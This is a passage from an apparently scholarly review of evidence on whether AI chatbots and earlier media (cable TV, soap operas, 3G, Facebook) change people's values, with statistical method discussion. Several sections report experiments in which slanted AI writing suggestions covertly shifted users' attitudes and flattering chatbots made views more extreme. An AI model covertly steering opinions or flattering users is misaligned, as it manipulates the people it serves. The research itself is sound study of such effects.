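Teng and colleagues report very large effects just after the chat, with Cohen's d (a difference divided by an SD) of 0.7 to 1.6. These figures are hard to compare with others because the ratings had already been sorted into high and low, which narrows their spread. In a pilot study where 42 people rated single acts, the SDs were 2.0 to 2.8 points. Measured against those SDs, the immediate shifts were about 0.2 SD towards leniency and 0.5 SD towards strictness.

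The rule for choosing a direction creates a further problem, called regression to the mean. A person's rating of an act varies somewhat from day to day. Those who gave an unusually high rating the first time will tend to give a lower one later, and those who gave an unusually low one will tend to go up, even if nobody tries to persuade them. If m is the average rating and r is the correlation between ratings two weeks apart, the expected later rating is

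E(later) = m + r × (first − m)

If m is 5.5 and r is 0.65, an act first rated 7.5 would fall to 6.8 without any persuasion, and an act first rated 3.2 would rise to 4.0. Regression alone would explain the whole two-week fall and about half of the two-week rise. The real correlation may be higher or lower. The main analysis could not detect this regression in the neutral conversations, because it averaged acts with high and low first ratings, and their movements towards the middle largely cancelled out.

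Teng and colleagues anticipated this objection and split the neutral acts into those rated above and below 5. Immediately after the chat, ratings of the discussed acts had moved significantly in both directions, while ratings of the matching neutral acts had not moved. This is good evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect.

Their evidence for persistence is weaker. They compared ratings just after the chat with those two weeks later. Among acts with high first ratings, the neutral ones fell during those two weeks, as regression to the mean predicts, while the discussed ones stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this to show that the persuasion lasted. However, the neutral acts' ratings were moving closer to those of the discussed acts, so the gap attributable to the chatbot was shrinking. They do not report the change from the first rating to the last in each of the split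 groups, which would settle the matter. Some of the effect may have lasted two weeks, but the published figures can't show how much.

Even a lasting effect would show only a change in how people judge particular acts. A change in an underlying value should also affect their judgments of similar acts, but participants re-rated only the acts they had seen at the start. Nobody knows whether someone who became more lenient about the manager also became more lenient about other favouritism. The ratings of how much punishment each person deserved also give little evidence of a change in values. The chatbot shifted them modestly at first, but after two weeks there was no longer an overall difference from the neutral conversations. Teng and colleagues point out, however, that they had instructed the chatbot to change only ratings of immorality, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgment.

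### Slanted writing help

Other experiments measured attitudes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in schools. As some of them typed, a language model offered phrases in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. On a five-point scale, their attitudes ended up nearly half a point more favourable to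 testing than those of people who wrote without help. The attitudes of a third group, who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, shifted less.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. This suggests seeing the suggestions was enough to cause it, though people who reject every suggestion may differ from the rest in other ways. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or have the AI's arguments fresher in mind. If the cause is fresher arguments, the effect should fade as people forget them.

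The second experiment measured 1,097 people's attitudes weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with slanted AI suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the position the suggestions favoured, and the control group did not. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

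Distrust of the AI does seem to make it less persuasive in open argument. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment on American adults' beliefs about economics, found that a chatbot changed people's views less when they perceived it as politically biased. Perhaps people resist more easily when they can see that a chatbot is arguing with them than when its words appear in their own essay.

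### Ordinary summaries and flattery

A model's ordinary answers may also move opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and 1968 student protests over ethnic representation. The summaries were either Wikipedia's or factually accurate ones by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

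Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 SD, although the researchers had not asked for any slant. When the researchers asked for a liberal framing, the difference was 0.28 SD. A conservative framing moved readers 0.13 SD in the other direction.

The result for the default summaries is less certain than it looks. When Shu and colleagues divided readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, they found no significant effect of those summaries in any group, and a further statistical test moderately supported there being no effect. But the overall effect is an average of the effects on the three groups, so if it was zero in each, it should have been about zero overall. Either the groups were too small to show a real but slight effect, or the overall difference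 is partly due to chance. The liberal framing worked in all three groups, while the conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives.

In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, says he had thought it quite likely that the study would find no effect. He would not expect these effects for well-known events such as the September 11 attacks, about which most people already have firm views. Basic values are presumably more like those views than like an opinion someone forms on first reading about a 1919 strike.

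Chatbots may also influence people by agreeing with them. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a field experiment, cites experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) and Cheng and colleagues (2026) on flattering chatbots. According to the proposal, users often preferred chatbots that validated them, even when the chatbots made their attitudes more extreme, increased their confidence or dependence, or reduced their intention to help others.

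More extreme views would be hard to detect in a national average. If flattery moved half the population 0.1 SD in one direction and the other half 0.1 SD in the opposite direction, the average would stay the same. A weaker intention to help others, by contrast, would be a shift in one direction. It would be a change in priorities if it lasted and extended beyond the situation people had discussed.

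Sorted by what they measured, the experiments provide much more evidence about attitudes than about values.

| Experiment | Outcome | Was the AI told to take a side? | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | value priorities | no | not detectable one task later |
| Teng and colleagues | judgments of particular acts | yes | reported at two weeks, but partly or wholly explicable by regression |
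| Jakesch and colleagues | attitude to social media | yes | measured only after writing |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | attitudes to five public issues | yes | short-term only |
| Shu and colleagues, default summaries | attitudes to strikes and school curricula | no | measured only after reading |
| Shu and colleagues, framed summaries | attitudes to strikes and school curricula | yes | measured only after reading |

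### How small shifts could add up

People who use a chatbot regularly may receive a new push in the same direction before the last one has faded. Suppose that each week's use moves a value by p, and that a share ρ (rho) of the accumulated shift survives until the following week. The shift after week t is

Sₜ = ρSₜ₋₁ + p

It stops growing when the amount lost each week equals the new push, which happens at

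S = p / (1 − ρ)

If conversations with AI shift a person's values by 0.02 SD each week and half of the accumulated shift persists from one week to the next, the total levels off at 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 SD. If 95% persists, the same conversations produce a total of 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 SD, which is ten times as large.

This simple model assumes that the push never weakens. With 99% retention, it predicts an implausibly large shift of 2 SD. A chatbot is unlikely to push people beyond its own position, so it may be better to assume that each week's use closes a fixed share of the remaining gap between the user's position and the chatbot's. The last column of the table assumes an initial gap of 0.5 SD, with 4% of the remaining gap closing each week. The first push is again 0.02 SD, but later ones are smaller.

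| Share surviving each week | Final shift with a constant push | Weeks to get halfway there | Final shift if the push weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 SD | 1 | 0.04 SD |
| 80% | 0.10 SD | 3 | 0.09 SD |
| 95% | 0.40 SD | 14 | 0.23 SD |
| 99% | 2.00 SD | 69 | 0.40 SD |

If half the population used chatbots in this way, a final shift of 0.04 SD would move the national average by 0.02 SD, and detecting that would take surveys of about 59,000 people. A final shift of 0.4 SD would move the average by 0.2 SD, which two ordinary surveys of 1,500 people would probably detect.

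The experiment by Rahman and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases. If a weekly conversation moved someone's priorities by 0.4 SD and only 5% of that shift remained a week later, it would still push them by 0.02 SD each week, which is far too little to detect with groups of 50. The near-complete fading within a session therefore does not rule out a lasting effect from repeated use.

Other experiments show that lasting effects are possible. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, unrelated to AI, that was designed to change people's values and had detectable effects four weeks later. They also cite Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that conversations with a language model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But beliefs about facts may be easier to change durably than values, because someone who learns that a claim is false has little reason to believe it again.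 Someone who gave more weight to success for ten minutes has not learned that her earlier view of family was wrong, so she could easily return to it.

*The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that people's opinions and voting preferences shifted more as they encountered more content with the same bias. One of its experiments used a simulated Alexa voice assistant with 477 people. Predicting the effect on values would also require knowing how much of the shift lasts between exposures in ordinary life.

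Retesting participants after one week and again after four would give a first estimate of how much of a shift persists. An initial shift of 0.4 SD would still be 0.33 SD after four weeks if 95% of it remained from each week to the next, but only 0.025 SD if 50% did. About 150 people in each group would be enough to detect a shift of 0.33 SD. More than one follow-up is necessary because much of a shift may vanish within minutes while the rest fades slowly.

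### A trial of ordinary use

Retesting people after one conversation would still not show how months of ordinary use affect their values. Some randomised trials of chatbots have run for longer, but the two that Teng and colleagues cite concern psychosocial effects and the treatment of mental illness. To test for effects on values, researchers would need to randomise access to a chatbot, let people use it as they like for several months, and give them a values questionnaire before, during and after.

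The proposal on political attitudes comes close to this design. It would randomly assign 600 to 900 adults to ordinary use of a chatbot, a version instructed to present several perspectives, or no access, and would question them again after three and six months. It would measure policy opinions and hostility between political camps rather than values, but its organisers could add a values questionnaire cheaply. Its size is a more serious limitation. With 200 to 300 people in each group and scores that correlate at 0.7 over six months, the smallest difference it could detect between two groups would be about 0.18 to 0.22 SD. According to the proposal, some people will ignore the chatbot they receive and some in the control group will use another one, which would make the difference smaller.

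Since nobody can stop a control group from using AI for half a year, an encouragement design may be more practical. Researchers choose people at random to receive something that makes use more likely, such as a free subscription, a lesson and weekly reminders, and leave everyone free to decide. Suppose that 60% of the encouraged group then use a chatbot every week, compared with 30% of the others, and that the two groups' average openness to change differs by 0.03 SD after six months. The encouragement brought in an extra 30% of people, so the estimated effect on each of them is

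0.03 / (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.10 SD

The comparison includes everyone who was encouraged to use AI, even those who ignored the offer, because people who accept such an offer may already have different values from those who do not.

The calculation is valid only if the encouragement affects values through chatbot use alone. A lesson that advertised chatbots as a way to get ahead at work might itself make people value achievement more, so the encouragement should be as neutral as possible. The estimate also applies only to people whose use depends on the encouragement, not to enthusiasts who would have used AI anyway or people who would refuse it regardless.

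The main drawback is that detecting a difference of 0.03 SD between the two groups would take more than 10,000 people in each, even if earlier and later scores had a correlation of 0.7. A stronger intervention would require far fewer people. If researchers paid regular users to give up chatbots for six months, and use fell to 10% in that group while it stayed at 90% in the other, the same effect on each user would produce a difference of 0.08 SD. About 1,500 people in each group would be enough to detect it. But this experiment would measure the effect of stopping, so it would miss any permanent changes in values that chatbots had already caused.

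Another option is to give regular chatbot users different versions of the same chatbot. For example, when users ask for advice, one version could tend to raise family obligations first and another their own ambitions. Few people would need persuading to use the chatbot, and comparing the groups would show whether the values a model expresses change its users' values. The comparison would not show how people would have changed without chatbots. Participants would also have to consent to a study of influence, perhaps without knowing which version they had.

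In any of these trials, a difference between the groups at the end of six months could reflect a lasting change in values or a temporary effect of AI use that continued until the day before. Repeating the questionnaire two or three months after the encouragement or payments end would help distinguish the two, provided that the groups' use of AI had become similar by then.

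## What did the arrival of television, radio and the internet do to values, and how was it shown?

Nobody can randomly assign whole countries to use or avoid chatbots for a decade, but economists found a substitute for such an experiment when studying earlier media. Television, mobile internet and Facebook each reached some places before others, often for reasons that had little to do with the values of the people there, so economists could compare how the early and late places changed. Their studies suggest that a new medium can change what people say about some issues in less than a year. But few of the studies measured values in the sense used here, and other researchers have disputed two of the best-known results.

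### Comparing two changes

Suppose researchers ask women in Indian villages whether they need permission to go to the market, and some of the villages get cable television before the researchers return to repeat the survey.

| Share of women who need permission | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages that got cable | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Villages that did not | 70% | 66% | −4 points |

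A comparison of the villages after cable arrived would suggest an effect of 16 points, but 10 of those points were there beforehand. A comparison of the cable villages with their own past would suggest 10 points, but the other villages were changing too. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

(50 − 60) − (66 − 70) = −10 − (−4) = −6 points

The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the two groups of villages and any change that affects both equally, such as a national recession. The remainder is the effect of cable only if, without cable, the cable villages would have changed as much as the others did, falling from 60% to 56%. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. If the cable villages would have fallen to 52% anyway because they were growing richer faster, the effect of cable would be 2 points instead of 6.

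Earlier surveys can make the parallel-trends assumption more or less plausible. If the two groups' values changed in parallel for years before cable arrived, they would probably have continued to do so without it. Researchers can also run a placebo test, which applies the same calculation to a period when nothing new arrived. Any "effect" it finds must come from something other than cable. Neither check would detect the effect of a new road or school that reached the same villages in the same year as cable.

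### When places are exposed at different dates

Most media spread over several years, and economists usually analysed this with a single regression:

y = βc + γ + δ + ε

Here y is a woman's answer in a given year, and c is 1 if her village has cable that year and 0 if not. γ (gamma) is her usual level, δ (delta) is the change all villages share that year, and ε is random error. β is meant to be the effect of cable.

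With two groups and two dates, this gives the same answer as the table above. With more dates, the answer can be badly wrong if the effect grows over time. Suppose that cable lowers the share of women who need permission by 2 points in its first year and 6 points in total by its second, and nothing else changes.

| Share of women who need permission | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages with cable from 2002 | 60% | 58% | 54% |
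| Villages with cable from 2003 | 60% | 60% | 58% |

Between 2001 and 2002, the share falls by 2 points in the early villages and stays the same in the late ones, so the comparison correctly gives an effect of −2 points. Between 2002 and 2003, the share falls by 2 points in the late villages and by 4 in the early ones, so the comparison makes cable appear to raise the share by 2 points. With equal numbers of villages in each group, the regression averages the two estimates and gives an effect of zero, although cable lowered the share in every village that got it.

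Researchers should compare places that have just received cable only with places that do not have it yet, because cable may still be changing the places that got it earlier.

### Cable television in rural India

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) used a survey that visited 2,700 households in 180 places, most of them villages, each year from 2001 to 2003. In 21 of these places, cable arrived between visits. It usually came when a local entrepreneur bought a satellite dish and charged nearby homes for a connection. Popular soap operas showed city families in which many women had jobs, ran businesses and controlled money.

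Cable had reached the average village only six or seven months before the interviewers returned. By then women reported more freedom to go out and more say in household decisions. They were less likely to call it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and less likely to want a son. Jensen and Oster equate some of the effects with about five years of education. That comparison can make the effects seem larger than they are, because women with five more years of schooling may differ only slightly in these attitudes.

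Cable entrepreneurs favoured richer and more densely populated villages, where more people could pay. A lasting difference in wealth cancels out of the calculation, but a difference in how fast villages were modernising would not. Jensen and Oster therefore tested whether changes in attitudes between the first two visits predicted which villages would get cable between the second and third. They did not, but fewer than 21 villages got cable in that time, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

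Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the published analysis with the original data and code and reproduced most of the results. The survey had asked women about six situations in which a husband might beat his wife. The arrival of cable reduced the number of situations in which women found a beating acceptable by 0.16 on average, equivalent to 16 in every 100 women each rejecting one more.

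This estimate has a standard error of 0.073. By the earlier formula for the minimum detectable effect, the study could reliably detect only a change of at least 2.8 × 0.073, or about 0.20 situations. If the true effect was 0.16, a study like this would miss it about four times in ten. Interviewing more women in the same villages would help only a little, because cable reached all the women in a village at once and only 21 places changed.

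Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found that one of the six questions was not the one Jensen and Oster had described. It was supposed to ask about a wife whose parents fail to provide expected money or jewellery, but after a suspected dowry murder in Tamil Nadu, the interviewers asked instead about a wife who misuses household money. About 80% of women there found a beating acceptable in that case, compared with 3.1% for the original question in a national survey. Without this item, the effect of cable falls to 0.11 situations and is no longer significant at the 5% level.

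The estimated effect of cable on the share of women who rejected beating in all six situations was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. This is consistent with the main result, because a woman who goes from accepting beating in four situations to accepting it in three has changed her attitude but still accepts beating. Television may therefore have made some women less tolerant of beatings for bad cooking without leading any more of them to think that a husband should never hit his wife.

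The economist Berk Özler, writing on a World Bank blog, accused the replicators of "running fast and loose" with an index whose overall result was significant. His objection is reasonable, because an analyst who tries enough versions of an index will eventually find one that shows no effect. But it does not apply to the misdescribed question, which is an error whatever the result.

The largest qualification is that cable mainly affected women with some education, which a national average would have hidden. Cable reduced the number of situations by 0.32 among these women, but by only 0.06 (0.32 − 0.26) among women with no education, who made up 53.8% of the sample.

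The data also show how a medium can affect people who do not own it. Among uneducated women in homes without a television, 38% watched at least once a week if their village had cable, compared with 7% if it did not. They presumably watched at a neighbour's house or in a public place. Comparing whole villages counts this exposure as part of the effect, which comparing owners with non-owners would not do.

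### Soap operas in Brazil and signal strength in Indonesia

Rede Globo, the network that made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas, reached different parts of the country at different dates. The families in its soap operas were much smaller than real Brazilian families. Using those dates and census data from 1970 to 1991, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, found significantly lower fertility among women in areas that received the network. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later years of childbearing, which suggests that women who already had children were deciding to stop.

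Television might lower fertility just by giving couples something else to do in the evening. To show that the programmes themselves mattered, La Ferrara and colleagues looked at their content and at the names parents gave their children, since a couple who name a baby after a character have clearly been paying attention to the story. But a census doesn't record why people have the number of children they do. A mother might stop at three because she now wants a career, because small families have come to seem respectable, or because she has realised that stopping is possible. Only the first would be a change in her values.

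In Indonesia, the time people spent watching or listening may have mattered more than the content. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2006) compared villages with stronger and weaker reception. Reception depends partly on terrain, such as hills between a village and a transmitter, which has nothing to do with how much villagers trust each other. Where reception was better, people spent more time with television and radio, took part in fewer social activities and reported less trust in others. The difference in participation was particularly large for local government activities and informal savings groups.

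Time spent watching television leaves less time for activities such as savings groups, so participation could fall even if people cared about their neighbours as much as before. This is a weaker explanation for the lower trust, although people may trust their neighbours less simply because they see less of them. Olken also examined how villages were run and found no effect on discussion in village meetings or on corruption in a road-building project.

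### Mobile internet and Facebook

The largest of these studies concerns 3G, the mobile networks that first made it practical for many people to browse the internet on a phone. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined data on the spread of these networks with Gallup polls of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. This comes to about 38 people per region per year. An average based on 38 people has a standard error of about 0.16 standard deviations, so a single region could show almost nothing, and the study's precision comes from the large number of regions.

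Guriev and colleagues found that, on average, approval of the government fell as mobile internet spread. The effect appeared only where the internet was uncensored, and it was stronger where governments censored traditional media. In the few countries with the least corruption, approval rose instead. When real scandals such as the Panama Papers came out, people in regions with 3G became more likely to see their government as corrupt.

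This pattern suggests that people learned something about their rulers. A man who has always valued honesty may stop approving of a minister when he reads about the minister's offshore account. His attitude has changed because he now believes something different about the minister, but his values are the same. A survey that measured only approval could not distinguish this from a change in how much he values authority or loyalty.

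Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time, while a long-running survey was already asking students about their health. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the rollout dates with the survey responses and found that students' mental health worsened when Facebook arrived at their college. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports that depression rose by 9% and generalised anxiety disorder by 12%, probably because students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

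Neither outcome is a value, but the study illustrates the method well and shows how quickly such results can date. The commentary *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the early site had profiles and friend lists but no content feed or general photo sharing, so the estimates apply to a service that no longer exists in that form. The colleges that got Facebook first also differed from those that got it later, since it began at Harvard. The result therefore depends on the assumption that students' mental health would otherwise have followed parallel trends at very different institutions.

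### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

In 2009 the American channel MTV began broadcasting *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about teenage mothers. In *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (2015), Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine concluded that the series had caused a sizeable fall in teenage births. They found that, over 18 months, births fell more in areas where more people watched. MinnPost's *16 and Pregnant helped teen birthrate fall, research finds* (2014) reports that they also found a significant rise in tweets about "birth control" and "abortion" within 48 hours of each episode. Because teenage abortions were also falling nationally, they thought fewer girls were becoming pregnant.

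The MTV series started everywhere at the same time, so Kearney and Levine could not compare areas that got it early with areas that got it late. They had to rely on differences in how many people watched, and viewers choose what to watch. If births in high-viewing areas had already been falling faster than elsewhere by 0.5 per 1,000 girls a year, they would have fallen by an extra 0.75 per 1,000 over 18 months even if the series had no effect.

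Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, argued that something like this had happened. They ran placebo tests and other checks and called the method problematic. The same calculation produced an effect in at least one period before the series existed.

Kearney and Levine (2016) made three arguments in a response with the same main title. They saw no sign that trends had diverged between 2005 and 2010, the years they had studied. They argued that a false result in one earlier period did not invalidate the sudden break in the trend when the TV series began. They also said their finding held under nearly all the alternative methods and periods their critics had tried.

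How much the earlier false result matters depends on how often births in high-viewing and low-viewing areas diverged. If they usually moved together and diverged only once, the break in 2009 is still informative. If they diverged often, 2009 could be another such divergence, and the few years before the series began would be too short a period to tell. The timing of the break is evidence of an effect, but 2009 was also a year of deep recession, which may have affected births more in some areas than in others.

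Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2019), in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, then reanalyzed the Twitter posts and Google searches and included the weeks without new episodes, which show how much people discussed birth control when there was nothing new to watch. With those weeks included, the link between the series and online interest in the subject became insignificant or negative. This does not refute an effect on births, since a girl can change her mind about pregnancy without tweeting about it, but it removes the evidence that Kearney and Levine had offered for how the effect came about.

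Neither side has changed its position. In *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner* (2018), Kearney and Levine maintained that their original article provides strong evidence of a sizeable reduction in teen births. Their case is weaker than the one for cable television in India, because the villages differed in whether they could get cable at all, while American teenagers differed mainly in what they chose to watch. Even if the series did reduce births, it may have done so by showing how hard it is to raise a baby at sixteen. That information could make a girl who already wanted to finish school more careful without changing her values.

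### Stated attitudes, behaviour and speed

Most of these studies report either what people said or what they did, and some report both.

| Study | What people said | What people did | When the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and Oster | less acceptance of beating, less preference for sons, more autonomy | fewer pregnancies, more girls in school (disputed) | after 6–7 months on average |
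| La Ferrara and colleagues | not measured in the census | had fewer children | between 1970 and 1991 |
| Olken | less trust | joined in fewer activities, no effect on road corruption | not shown by comparing reception |
| Guriev and colleagues | less approval of government | in Europe, fewer votes for governing parties and more for populists | between 2008 and 2017 |
| Braghieri and colleagues | worse mental health, more trouble with studies | not the main outcome | around the years of Facebook's rollout |
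| Kearney and Levine | more tweets about birth control (disputed) | fewer teenage births (disputed) | 48 hours for tweets, 18 months for births |

Researchers can check stated attitudes against behaviour. Jensen and Oster acknowledge that television may have taught women what an interviewer would like to hear. If so, women's perception of the norm changed, but their own attitudes may not have. The American ruling on same-sex marriage had this effect, changing perceived norms but not personal attitudes. Jensen and Oster therefore give weight to pregnancies and school enrolment, which are harder to misreport. They measured fertility by whether a woman was pregnant, so a change could appear within months.

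The enrolment evidence depends heavily on what the analyst includes. In school records from Tamil Nadu, Iversen and Palmer-Jones first found that enrolment among one group of girls rose by about 3.6% for each year of access to cable. When they accounted for the quality of school buildings and teaching in English, the figure fell to 0.1%. Villages with better schools had probably had cable for longer. Some other versions of the analysis still showed an effect, but the enrolment data are weak confirmation that attitudes had changed.

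The speed of these effects is also hard to compare, because researchers cannot detect a change until their next survey. In a census taken every ten years, an effect will look slow even if couples changed their plans within months. Early effects also may not last, so a study of the first years after television arrives could overestimate the long-run effect. Jensen and Oster cite research from Brazil suggesting that people watch most intently, and are most influenced by television, in those years.

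### What made the comparisons possible

The strongest studies compared people whose exposure differed for reasons they had not chosen, such as a hill that blocked the signal or a network that had not yet reached their area. A network's expansion can still depend on the local population, because broadcasters want viewers who can afford what advertisers sell. La Ferrara and colleagues therefore checked whether differences between areas explained their result and concluded that they did not appear to.

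Uniform content also made television's effects easier to detect. Everyone within range of Globo saw the same small families, so researchers could predict before looking at the data that fertility would fall. The internet shows different things to different people. The arrival of 3G raised approval of some governments and lowered approval of others, depending on how corrupt they were, and these effects partly cancel out in an average.

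Measuring the effect also required people whom the new medium had not reached. But even in rural Indian villages without cable, most women in homes with a television already watched the state broadcaster every week. Comparing villages with and without cable therefore shows the effect of adding cable's programmes, not the effect of television itself.

Finally, somebody had to have asked the right questions before the medium arrived. None of the surveys was designed to study media. The Indian one was about ageing, the students' survey was about health, and the Brazilian data came from the national census. Researchers could reconstruct earlier attitudes or behaviour only because these surveys were already running. AI's spread may fail to meet several of these conditions.

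### Did studies that found nothing go unpublished?

The published record may exaggerate how much media change people, even if nobody involved is dishonest. Suppose that a new medium shifts an attitude by 0.05 SD, and that many teams study it with a standard error of 0.05 SD. Only about one team in six will get a significant result in the right direction. If journals accept only those results, the published effects will average about 0.12 SD, or two and a half times the true effect.

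Iversen and Palmer-Jones warn that many economic studies are too small in this way, and their calculations suggest that the Indian survey was too. The size of the distortion is unknown because nobody can count the studies that researchers abandoned. The 3G study is less vulnerable to it than the Indian survey because it covered over two thousand regions.

Some disappointing results were published. Iversen and Palmer-Jones cite research on *Hum Log*, a soap opera that Indian television broadcast three times a week in 1984 and 1985, partly to promote equality for women. It reached 90% of the audience in the north of the country, and viewers became deeply involved with the characters, but watching it did not make them more aware of women's issues. They also cite a study in which an entertainment film about an Indian public works scheme improved people's perceptions of the scheme but did not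 change their behaviour.

Null results also appear in papers with a positive main finding, where they are easier to publish than on their own. Olken, for example, had a null result for corruption in his study of Indonesian villages. The full list of outcomes in each study is therefore a better guide than its title or summary to how often a new medium leaves attitudes unchanged. Researchers can also publicly register their outcomes and methods before they see the data, so that others can tell when a planned result was not reported.

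## Can AI's effect be separated from everything else that changed in the same years?

Chatbots spread while many countries were recovering from the pandemic and prices were rising quickly. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the same year OpenAI released ChatGPT, short videos became a major source of news for young adults, and Americans had a divisive presidential election. Any of these could have changed what people consider important. AI also reached most countries almost at once, so researchers have no large group of places that got it years later to use as a comparison. They can still compare some people and places, but most comparisons so far either were too brief to show a change in values or measured something else.

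### The pandemic, prices and war

Psychologists were already tracking values when the pandemic began, so its effects on them are better documented than those of other recent events. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues found in *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* that Australians' value priorities had been stable for three years before the pandemic. By April 2020, conservation values had become more important to them and openness to change less important.

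Other countries changed differently. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch, 2024) reviews a Polish study in which independent thinking, one part of openness, became more important during the first lockdown. In Slovenia, people's ratings of all four higher-order groups of values fell and then recovered. Scores of relative importance cannot all fall together, so the Slovenians may just have rated everything lower for a while.

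Hannes and colleagues studied 1,328 German students in four rounds from January 2019 to January 2022. The students weighed twelve values while working through a real decision of their own. During the second lockdown, they gave more weight to intellectual fulfilment and nature, and less to family and partner. These changes mostly reversed, but their greater emphasis on freedom and independence lasted longer.

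A researcher can't subtract a standard "pandemic effect" from each country's figures, because even the direction of the change varied between countries. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* found that self-direction was 0.28 points lower in 2022 than in 2018, while conservation values had not changed significantly. Other events in those four years may have caused part of the decline.

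Recovery from a shock can also look like an effect of AI. If a country's average openness was 4.30 in 2019, fell to 4.20 in April 2020 and returned to 4.30 by 2026, a panel that used 2020 as its "before AI" measurement would find a rise of 0.10 points, or about 0.12 SD, even though openness was no higher than in 2019. Hannes and colleagues cite research by Verkasalo and others in which values returned to their earlier levels between eleven days and five months after the September 11 attacks. A measurement from early 2022 might therefore avoid most of the pandemic's temporary effects, but by then prices were rising fast and the war in Ukraine had begun or was about to.

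There is less evidence about those two causes. Hannes and colleagues cite studies that found changes in values after the 2008 financial crisis and after wars, but these do not show how much the events of 2022 mattered. Inflation can also change answers without changing values, as it did on the old materialism index, which included an item on "fighting rising prices". A researcher looking for an effect of AI should leave such questions out.

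### Short videos during an election

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, measured the influence of online video directly. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. They encouraged others to follow creators who avoided politics. To make sure people watched, the researchers offered some participants $20 for correctly answering questions about the videos every two weeks. These participants watched about 11 to 15 videos by each creator.

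Around the election, the policy attitudes of people with the progressive creators were about 0.1 SD more liberal than those of people with the non-political ones, partly because the second group became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think the incentives led this group to spend more time on social media when right-leaning content was prominent there. If so, more time on a platform can shift attitudes even when the videos a person set out to watch are not political.

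An effect of 0.1 SD is as large as many plausible effects of AI on its users. If chatbot users also watch more political video than non-users, a researcher could easily mistake the videos' influence for the chatbots'. However, Chmel and colleagues measured attitudes during a few unusually political months, and video may affect broad values less.

### Paying people to leave

Economists and political scientists have also paid people to stop using social media. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) describes an American trial in which 580 people deactivated Facebook for four weeks while 1,081 others kept using it. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial during the 2022 French presidential election, with 2,246 people who were willing to leave Facebook for €80, and pools the results with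 those of earlier trials.

| Change in media use | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, pooled trials | well-being | +0.05 SD |
| Leaving Facebook, pooled trials | political knowledge | −0.09 SD |
| Leaving Facebook, pooled trials | political or ethnic polarisation | about zero |
| Following progressive creators instead of non-political ones | policy attitudes | about 0.1 SD |

The combined effect on polarisation was zero, but results differed between countries. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, leaving Facebook reduced partisan polarisation in the American trial. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, it made people more hostile to other ethnic groups. That trial took place in the week when Bosnians commemorate the Srebrenica genocide, and people who left Facebook may have missed expressions of regret from the other side. Social media's effect may therefore depend on what people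 would otherwise have seen there.

Changing what people see on Facebook can also have little effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment during the 2020 election that cut the content 23,377 American users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The researchers found no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes and beliefs.

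These trials suggest that changing social media use for a few weeks typically moves people by 0.1 SD or less. Social media's effect on a population since 2020 could be larger, because a month's break may not undo years of use, and people who leave still have friends on social media. Many participants also leave only partly. The French survey firm checked that accounts stayed deactivated, but only 35% to 38% of the people it had asked to leave said midway through that they never looked at their feed.

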